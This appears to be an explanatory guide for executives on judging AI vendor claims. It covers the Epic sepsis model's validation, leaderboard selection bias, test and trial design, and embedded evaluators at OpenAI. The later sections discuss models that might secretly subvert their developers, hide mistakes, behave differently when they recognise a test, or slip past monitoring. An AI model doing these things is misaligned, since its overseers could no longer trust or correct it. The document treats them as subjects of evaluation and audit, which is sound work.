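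The approval rule at MD Anderson failed because it applied to each contract separately. The network operator could make the same mistake. If its board reviews only contracts above 10 million dollars, it would never review the 9-million-dollar installation. The board should add up every contract the project needs, including likely renewals, and approve or reject the total, which is 45.4 million dollars with the consultancy's fee.

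## Performance claims supplied by the seller

The network operator's technology chief and consultancy get much of their information about the AI system from the company that wants to sell it. Suppose the vendor claims the system restores power 30% faster after faults. As evidence, the vendor offers a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks that many systems attempt), the results of a pilot at another electricity company, and the name of a satisfied customer.

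All of this may be accurate, but the vendor chose which faults to include and may have left out those caused by storms. It measured speed, not how many plans the human planners had to correct. It also chose what to compare the system with, and a system that is 30% faster than planners working by hand might be no faster than an ordinary scheduling program. A vendor that has run twenty pilots will naturally talk about the best one.

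External validation means testing a system on data and in a setting that its developer did not choose. Several American hospitals have done this with one widely used tool, and their results often differed widely from the developer's.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Epic advertised the number. But Epic released no peer-reviewed studies of the model's accuracy and treated the model as a trade secret, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Transparency* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas.

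Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. News reports often misdescribe the measure as the share of patients the model classifies correctly.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an area under the curve of 0.63. Their counts, with an alert at any score of 6 or more, give this table:

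| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, which is a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and 88% of the stays with alerts did not involve sepsis.

So many alerts were false partly because sepsis is uncommon. Write p for the share of stays with sepsis, s for the sensitivity, and f for the share of other stays in which the model raises an alert anyway. Then

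share of alerts that are true = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

At Michigan, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Since 6.6% of patients had sepsis, 12% of its alerts were correct. At the same flagging rates, 66% of alerts would be correct in a vendor's test where half the patients had sepsis, but only 4% in a hospital where 2% did. A buyer who hears that most of a tool's alerts are correct should therefore ask how common the problem was among the test cases.

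Overall accuracy is even less helpful. The model classified 80% of the Michigan stays correctly, but a device that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

Alerts are most valuable for patients whom the doctors have overlooked. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays in which it raised an alert.

### Why Epic's own figure was higher

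Epic could get its higher figure without falsifying anything because it used a different definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that the company's analysis wasn't wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted all cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

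Michigan researchers later tested the older model at different points in a patient's stay. It correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data encode the clinicians' own suspicions. A comparable system for the network operator would predict a fault after the control room had sent out a crew.

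Epic objected that the 2021 study ignored the analysis and "required fine tuning" that must come before real use, MedCity News (2021) reported. Some hospitals benefited from the model after refining it, which took them at least a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic's criticism of the study is fair, but it also weakens the sales claim, because a figure on an information sheet is of limited use to a hospital that has to work for a year to reach it.

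Other hospitals' tests agree with Michigan's on average but vary a lot. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the outside tests of the original model and got an area under the curve of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one network, the results ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre would therefore learn little from a community hospital's good results.

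Outside tests can also support a seller's figures. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate scored 0.79 in outside tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own. Its end-of-life model scored 0.76, against 0.89. A buyer could not have told from Epic's figures which of the two to believe. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the outside tests mostly covered its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally.

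### Payments to hospitals

In July 2021, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to 1 million dollars for adopting its predictive algorithms. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the payments came through an "honor roll" programme that Epic had started in 2017. Hospitals could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if they started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades.

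Epic answered that it does not charge for the sepsis model and that the programme is voluntary. Hospitals had to use some tool for early detection of sepsis, but it could come from another vendor or from the hospital itself, so the programme did not pay them specifically for choosing Epic's model. Still, a hospital that already kept its records in Epic's software could switch on Epic's model for free, so it had little reason to use another tool.

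The payments matter to other buyers because those buyers treat adoption as evidence of quality. When hundreds of hospitals use a tool, buyers naturally assume that many of those hospitals tested it and liked the results. That evidence is weaker if they also earned money by adopting it.

Epic also said that deaths from sepsis fell by 22% at Prisma Health after its hospitals began using the model, and by 7% at Yale. Results like these would matter more than any area under the curve, because hospitals use the tool to save lives. But deaths can also fall because staff pay more attention to sepsis or doctors start diagnosing milder cases.

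Chance alone can supply a vendor with success stories too. Suppose 300 hospitals install a useless tool, and each has a 5% chance of seeing its deaths fall by a fifth for unrelated reasons. The vendor can then expect 15 customers with impressive results. A buyer should itself choose which customers to phone, and ask each one what it received from the vendor.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems that had each tuned it first. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had claimed 0.83 to 0.86, so its claim held up this time.

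Only part of the difference between these numbers and the 0.63 from 2021 is due to the new model. The 2021 study covered admitted patients. The new one also included people who visited the emergency department and went home, who are usually easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis. On the new study's patients, the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model scored higher than the old one at every site, but by less than a comparison with 0.63 would suggest.

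Most of the alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold also differed between hospitals. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's setting.

Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the researchers excluded sepsis cases that began in that period. The excluded cases made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

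Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new model on patients for more than five months, without showing clinicians the scores, before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis was used. A seller could truthfully quote any of the three. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, that figure was 0.75.

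A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medical Center, tested the new model without local tuning. When they counted each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant score, the area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they counted each prediction separately, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Local tuning would probably have improved both results. A nurse who has to answer every alert would care more about the second count, while someone drawing up a daily watch list might reasonably use the first.

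Epic's separate sepsis model for children shows that a reassuring number can provide almost no information. In 166,943 emergency visits in New York, the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. When it raised no alert, the child was free of sepsis 99% of the time, but sepsis was so rare that a tool that never raised an alert would also have been right about more than 99% of the children. Epic replied that the researchers used different criteria for sepsis and that children at an Atlanta hospital got fluids faster after the hospital adopted the model.

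More than 100 health care organisations still used the original adult model in August 2025, years after the Michigan results. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the new model reduces deaths, so that question remains open.

### Leaderboards and coding benchmarks

Buyers of general-purpose AI models often start with public rankings. By 2025, the most influential was Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes measure what people like, which can differ from what is good for them, as OpenAI found when an update made its model flatter users.

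*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if every score was obtained honestly. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but each score contains a random error of typically about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead would have been real.

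The large developers also got more data from the contests. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test used the same kind of questions as the Arena, so the model may not have improved at anything else.

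Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard and would gain from the changes the researchers propose. They disclose this and say their study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. After they raised the matter in November 2024, LMArena published a policy promising to sample models consistently, but the researchers say the disparities continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses and think some of the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large developers, much as an auditor gives way to a client.

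A buyer can ask the vendor how many versions it tested and whether the version for sale is the one that earned the score. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the two were the same on Chatbot Arena.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2026 that widely used coding benchmarks contained faulty tasks. For example, a task's automatic check can reject correct programs. If 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have this fault, a model that solves everything correctly will score 90%, and a model that scores 96% has probably seen some of the expected answers in training. OpenAI sells coding models and may prefer some benchmarks to others, but anyone with the task and its check can confirm such a fault.

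### A test on the buyer's own cases

The network operator planned to have its consultancy test the AI system on last year's recorded faults. The test was a good idea, but the consultancy hopes to install the system, so it has an interest in the result. The operator's head of internal audit, who reports to the board and has no bonus tied to the rollout, should choose the cases and hold the results. The consultancy can still run the software.

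The vendor may tune the system on older records but should not see the test cases beforehand. Mass General Brigham trained its sepsis model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. The operator could likewise let the vendor tune the system on one year's switching jobs, then test it on jobs from a later year.

The chief executive signs a page of criteria before anyone sees a result. The system must never produce a plan that leaves a line live where a crew would work. Planners must not need to correct more than 2% of its plans, the same rate as for their own. The system must also be at least 10% faster than the ordinary scheduling program, because a smaller gain would be little return for the extra money.

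The rarer the failure the company wants to rule out, the more test cases it needs. If n independent tests all come back clean, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the engineer's 100 clean tests left a rate of nearly 3% possible. After 3,000 clean plans, the operator could rule out rates above about 0.1%, or four dangerous plans a year if the system makes 4,000 plans a year. But if only 150 of the test cases came from storms, the failure rate in storms could still be as high as 2%. In that case, the planners should keep control of storm switching until there is more evidence.

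If a planner needs 20 minutes to check each plan and costs 90 dollars an hour, checking 3,000 plans costs 90,000 dollars. Preparing the records might cost another 60,000 and an independent statistician 50,000. The total of 200,000 dollars is less than half a percent of the 45.4 million the project would cost.

Write q for the probability that the system is unsuitable. Suppose the test would stop 80% of unsuitable purchases, each of which would cost 14 million dollars in payments to the vendor even if the operator left after a year. Suppose it would also wrongly reject 10% of suitable systems, at a cost of 5 million in lost benefits each time. In millions of dollars, the test is worth its price whenever

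0.8 × 14q − 0.1 × 5 × (1 − q) > 0.2, so q > 6%.

This leaves out accidents and the cost of installation, and including them would make the test even more worthwhile. A small hospital is in a harder position because it would pay nearly as much for a test as a large one would. It could share the work with hospitals that treat similar patients, then check the threshold on its own.

### The trial and its stopping rule

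Recorded cases cannot show how planners will behave once they are using the system. If the system passes the test, the operator should run it for six months in the two districts where the chief executive was willing to let it plan switching.

The trial should stop at once if even one plan would have left a line live for a crew. For ordinary errors, the auditor could stop the trial if planners had to correct 10 or more plans in any batch of 200. A system that matches the planners' error rate of 2% would have less than a 1% chance of stopping the trial on any one batch, while a system whose plans need correction 8% of the time would have about a 96% chance.

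The rule has to be set before the trial because people can find good news in almost any six months. Suppose a poor system has a 30% chance of looking good in any one month by luck. If the technology chief can choose which of the six months to show the board, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. This is the same kind of selection as publishing the best of 27 scores, and the technology chief may not notice doing it.

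A non-specialist can often find signs of a poor pilot. If the report covers 600 switching jobs and the two districts had 900, someone should explain why the other 300 were left out. The auditor should also compare the plans the system produced with the ones crews carried out, because conscientious planners may fix bad plans without recording the correction. Vendor engineers may have done the same. If three of them sat in the control room throughout the trial, the results reflect support that the operator will not have after the rollout.

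The goal may also change during the project, as it did when MD Anderson's project moved from one cancer to another. A trial meant to test whether a system shortens power cuts may end up reporting how much the planners liked using it. If the technology chief asks for another three months after a missed target, the chief executive should first have them state in writing what result would lead them to recommend stopping.

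## Outside evaluators and auditors

Suppose the network operator's vendor built its agent system on a model from a frontier developer. The operator can test how well the system plans switching, but it can't examine how the developer trained the underlying model or what the model did before its release. The developer's own chief executive hears about the model mostly from people who work for the company that wants to sell it. The operator and the chief executive can both learn something from outside evaluators, but the developer usually decides how much those evaluators see and often has a say in what they publish.

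### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator answers a question about a model or its safeguards. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself and looks for signs that a developer could lose control of its models. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company, works on interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from the computations inside it.

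Once a model is public, an evaluator can often test it without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists, among past assessments, two DeepSeek models that METR tested in early 2025 with no company involvement. In the same months, METR tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers.

An auditor checks an organisation's practices and claims against a stated standard and gives an opinion. Suppose a developer claims that its software monitors everything its agents do. An evaluator might test whether the software detects a forbidden action. An auditor would find out which agents the software covers, who reads its alerts, and how they responded to the last ten. The software could pass the evaluator's test even if half the company's agents ran without it.

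Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They want audits to cover the whole organisation, including models that only its employees use. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

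Best practice in January 2026 reached only the lowest of these levels, according to Brundage and colleagues. They recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two are not yet feasible. An executive who hears about an audit of an AI company should therefore ask how much the auditors had to take on trust.

Some recent work falls between an evaluation and an audit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed companies instead of single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then the public report. The companies approved any confidential information that METR wanted to disclose publicly.

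Evaluators can also check a developer's methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it trained a version to perform harmful tasks so it could estimate how dangerous someone else could make the model. It asked outside assessors to review this experiment, which few organisations could have repeated. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the assessors' comments led to changes, and the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Other leaders should keep similar records so they can see where their staff disagreed with an outsider.

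### Altman's promise and the November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that development should slow to give work on preventing risks time to keep up with more capable models. Anthropic also pledged to give independent evaluators the access an employee has. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" too.

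On 22 September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff it calls "embedded assessors" because they work on its premises.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Agreed scope |
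|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
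| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. OpenAI and METR plan a later assessment of the company's monitoring.

Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports both views.

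OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The agreements can give valuable access and still fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. This is strong evidence because Transluce agreed to the terms and has little reason to make them sound worse than they are. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the agreements fall short of the promise. He adds that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not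 mention Altman's promise. ITPro reports that OpenAI agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

How much an adviser's independence protects a leader depends on several things, including access to information and freedom to publish, which a developer can limit separately. An evaluator may refuse all payment but see only what the developer selects, or may see nearly everything but be unable to publish it.

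### Who pays, and in what form

OpenAI said in its 2025 account of outside testing that it offers all its assessors direct payment, free use of its models, or both. Payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it devices and a workspace.

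Like a consultancy, a paid evaluator may hope for another contract. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator 2 million dollars a year, and a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected

(0.90 − 0.60) × 2,000,000 = 600,000 dollars.

If a harsh report carries an expected loss of 600,000 dollars, an evaluator with a total income of 3 million dollars stands to lose a fifth of it, and the director may have to think about dismissing staff. For an evaluator with an income of 40 million, the expected loss is 1.5%. Limiting the share of income an evaluator may get from one client would therefore make harsh reports easier to write. With a limit of 10%, the expected loss from the same report would be at most 3% of the evaluator's income.

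But only a few companies train frontier models. An evaluator paid equally by five of them, with no other income, would get 20% of its income from each. To meet a 10% limit on income from any one client, it would need donors, public money or customers in other industries, and it might have to turn down work it was best qualified to do.

Evaluators who refuse money from developers still depend on them for access. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR free access to models, which it needs for its evaluations and research. If a developer withdrew this access, METR could still test public models, but it would know much less about what happens before a release. Even without a threat, the risk of losing access can influence whether an evaluator writes "weak" or "inadequate" in a report.

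Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars and that Goodfire turned it down. If this is true, Goodfire's owners know their client might make them very rich, although their refusal also suggests they valued staying separate. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, since OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of the findings. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider shouldn't count it as an independent judgement of the company.

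Anthropic has approached its own pledge differently, by paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants laws to require testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. A legal requirement would make evaluators less dependent on each developer's goodwill and would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

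### What evaluators may see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late for some dangers. A developer's staff often use a model long before the public does, so it can cause harm inside the company first. Some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

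Apollo argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from this, but the July attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for its argument. According to Apollo, the problem arose so early in development that testing the final model could not have caught it.

Under the November agreements, OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, which can include source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

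That last promise is sensible but hard to check, because a record of an embarrassing failure may also contain details of how OpenAI trains its models. Only OpenAI knows whether the embarrassment or the training details made it hesitate.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly arguing about access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, adds that neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

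An invented example shows why a narrow scope could matter so much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training has taught one of a developer's models to hide its mistakes. If it has, the fault arose in one of eight stages of training, all equally likely. An evaluator with a perfect test examines one stage and finds nothing. The probability that the fault exists falls only to

(0.5 × 7/8) / (0.5 × 7/8 + 0.5) = 47%.

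After six clean stages, the probability would be 20%. But the largest stage may be the riskiest. If half of all such faults arise there, a clean result from that stage alone reduces the probability to 33%. Chen's reply is therefore relevant, since the largest stage is a reasonable place to look first, but Meinke is right that a clean result there can't rule out faults in the others.

One of the four claims in Apollo's task is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Subversion here means trying to undermine the training or controls meant to make a model or its successors behave as intended. Suppose OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions with the models, and Apollo checked 10,000 of them at random and found no attempts. When n randomly chosen cases are all clean, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so up to about 300 of the million sessions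 could contain an attempt. Apollo could honestly report that attempts are rare, but not that there were none.

Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be better than false reassurance, but six people would have little to show for four months' work, which is a good reason for Apollo to complain now.

METR's scope is also narrower than it wanted. In October, it proposed a way to assess the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do. It wrote that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was "less expansive", Mother Jones reports. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but readers can check the footnote themselves.

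Evaluators also need time. Three outside researchers went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company first gave them two days on site, then invited them back for four more. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Four months is a great improvement, though an assessor who has to wait a week for each permission can lose much of that time.

### Whom they may question

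Developers can limit an evaluator's questions by choosing who answers them. OpenAI selects which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally.

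OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control these conversations. An employee might reveal a trade secret without noticing, or repeat a rumour as fact. But Von Arx says that employees also "help you find your blind spots", and evaluators can only suggest people they have already heard of.

Suppose five employees know about a serious problem, and each would tell an assessor with a probability of 30% if the conversation stayed private. The chance that the assessor hears about it from at least one of them is then

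1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

If each employee has only a 5% chance of speaking when the company has to know, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 23%. After the dismissals in October, employees very likely feel a difference between the two cases. A developer's chief executive should also want the higher figure, because the managers who approve the interviews may be responsible for the problem.

OpenAI also has some control over who does the assessment. Transluce staff need its approval to work on its premises, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer would presumably look hardest for ties to its competitors, but anyone relying on the assessment should worry at least as much about ties to the developer.

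It also matters who chooses what to assess. In September, OpenAI published four areas in which it wanted outside assessments and seven principles for assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A company often knows best where its systems are weak, so its suggestions are useful, but someone else should be able to add to them. For this reason, METR's freedom to set priorities within the training run is valuable, even though OpenAI chose the run.

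Transluce can take disagreements about access or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, which gives the board a source of information that doesn't pass through management. OpenAI still decides whether to grant any extra access Transluce requests.

### What they may publish

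OpenAI has loosened its control over publication within a year, at least for some evaluators.

| Agreement | OpenAI's control over publication | What evaluators may tell readers about that control |
|---|---|---|
| Contract excerpts published in November 2025 | Written approval before publication | Little, because the contract terms were confidential |
| Pilot with METR and Redwood Research, July and August 2026 | A broad public summary only, with redactions | Not what OpenAI had redacted |
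| Transluce, November 2026 | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research, November 2026 | Redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

The summer pilot tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site and had them work on company devices that never left the building. The company received a 61-page report and the public got a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A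 leader who commissions such a review should pay for a second visit to check the fixes.

Readers can judge a report better if they know whether anything was cut from it. Suppose 30% of evaluations uncover a serious problem, and developers remove half of these findings before publication. If evaluators can't disclose the cuts, there is about an 18% chance that a report that mentions no serious problem omits one. Suppose instead that evaluators must disclose cuts, and developers also make harmless cuts in 20% of the evaluations that found nothing serious. If a report mentions no serious problem, the chance that it omits one is then about 52% if it discloses a cut and zero if it doesn't.

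In this example, readers never see the secret evidence, but they know which reports to distrust. This only works if evaluators mention the cuts, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back may understate them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Both of Apollo's planned reports will include the questions it could not assess. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare assessments without deciphering each contract.

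Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Attestation protects OpenAI against an employee's careless remark and makes the company responsible for the statement. But the employees' most useful remarks may be opinions, such as that a deadline was too short for proper tests, which a company won't readily attest to and nobody can establish from a log.

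Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public knows least about these models, and Apollo's case for embedded evaluation is based largely on the risks they create. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so the restriction hurts outsiders much more than the board. A hospital or network operator will not see those findings and will have to depend on the committee to act on them.

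Publication can also come too late to influence a decision. OpenAI's principles for assessors say that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. That is normal practice for security flaws, since an early report could help an attacker. The delay protects fewer people when the finding is, for example, that a model misleads its users. If the company gets 90 days and plans to release the model in 30, customers will have used it for two months before they read the warning.

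### People who move between developer and evaluator

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit roles, in either direction.

An evaluator's staff may hope to work for the company they are judging. Suppose a researcher earns 200,000 dollars a year and thinks she has a 20% chance of being offered a job there at 700,000. If a harsh report would reduce that chance to 5%, it costs her

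(0.20 − 0.05) × 500,000 = 75,000 dollars

in expected pay for the first year alone. A two-year cooling-off period would make the job more distant and less certain, so she would have less reason to think about it while writing. It would probably not remove the temptation.

Someone who moves from a developer to an evaluator may have to judge systems they helped build, or the work of former colleagues they still like. They may also be the only person on the team who knows where to look for problems. Because frontier developers employ many of the people who know this, very long cooling-off periods could leave evaluators independent but less competent. A former employee could instead join the evaluator immediately and work on other companies' models during the cooling-off period.

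Developers also have a reason to want such rules. The Straits Times reports that they worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals. A waiting period before evaluators can join any other developer would reduce that risk and might make companies more willing to share information.

Former employees may also own shares in the developer. If an expert holds $3 million in shares and a harsh report would reduce the company's value by 1%, the report would cost her $30,000. A colleague with shares in a competitor might gain from the same report. Both could sell their shares before they start work, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Until they sell, it would be safer for them to explain technical details to the team and leave the conclusions to others. An evaluator should apply the same precautions to its directors, since they decide which reports it publishes.

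### Rules for auditors

Financial auditors have struggled to stay independent for decades, and the rules that govern them are an obvious model for AI auditing. Besides cooling-off periods, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

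An invented case shows how much shopping can distort the result. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe developer. If the developer can try five auditors and publish only the best opinion, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

This assumes that the auditors judge independently, but real auditors would make some of the same mistakes. The developer also wouldn't need five full audits, since a few preliminary conversations might show which firm was likely to be lenient. Requiring every audit to go on a public register would stop the developer from hiding four bad opinions, but the preliminary conversations would remain private.

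Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of merely confirming the company's. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also propose that each audit opinion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do, because a change to a model can make an accurate finding misleading within days.

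Their proposals have 48 authors, six of whom work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. Others work for an AI insurance company and a product testing company. Organisations like these would gain customers if audits became normal, so the authors have a conflict of interest too. They also know better than most people what developers refuse to show. Their independence rules would limit what evaluators can earn, so profit is an unlikely motive for proposing them.

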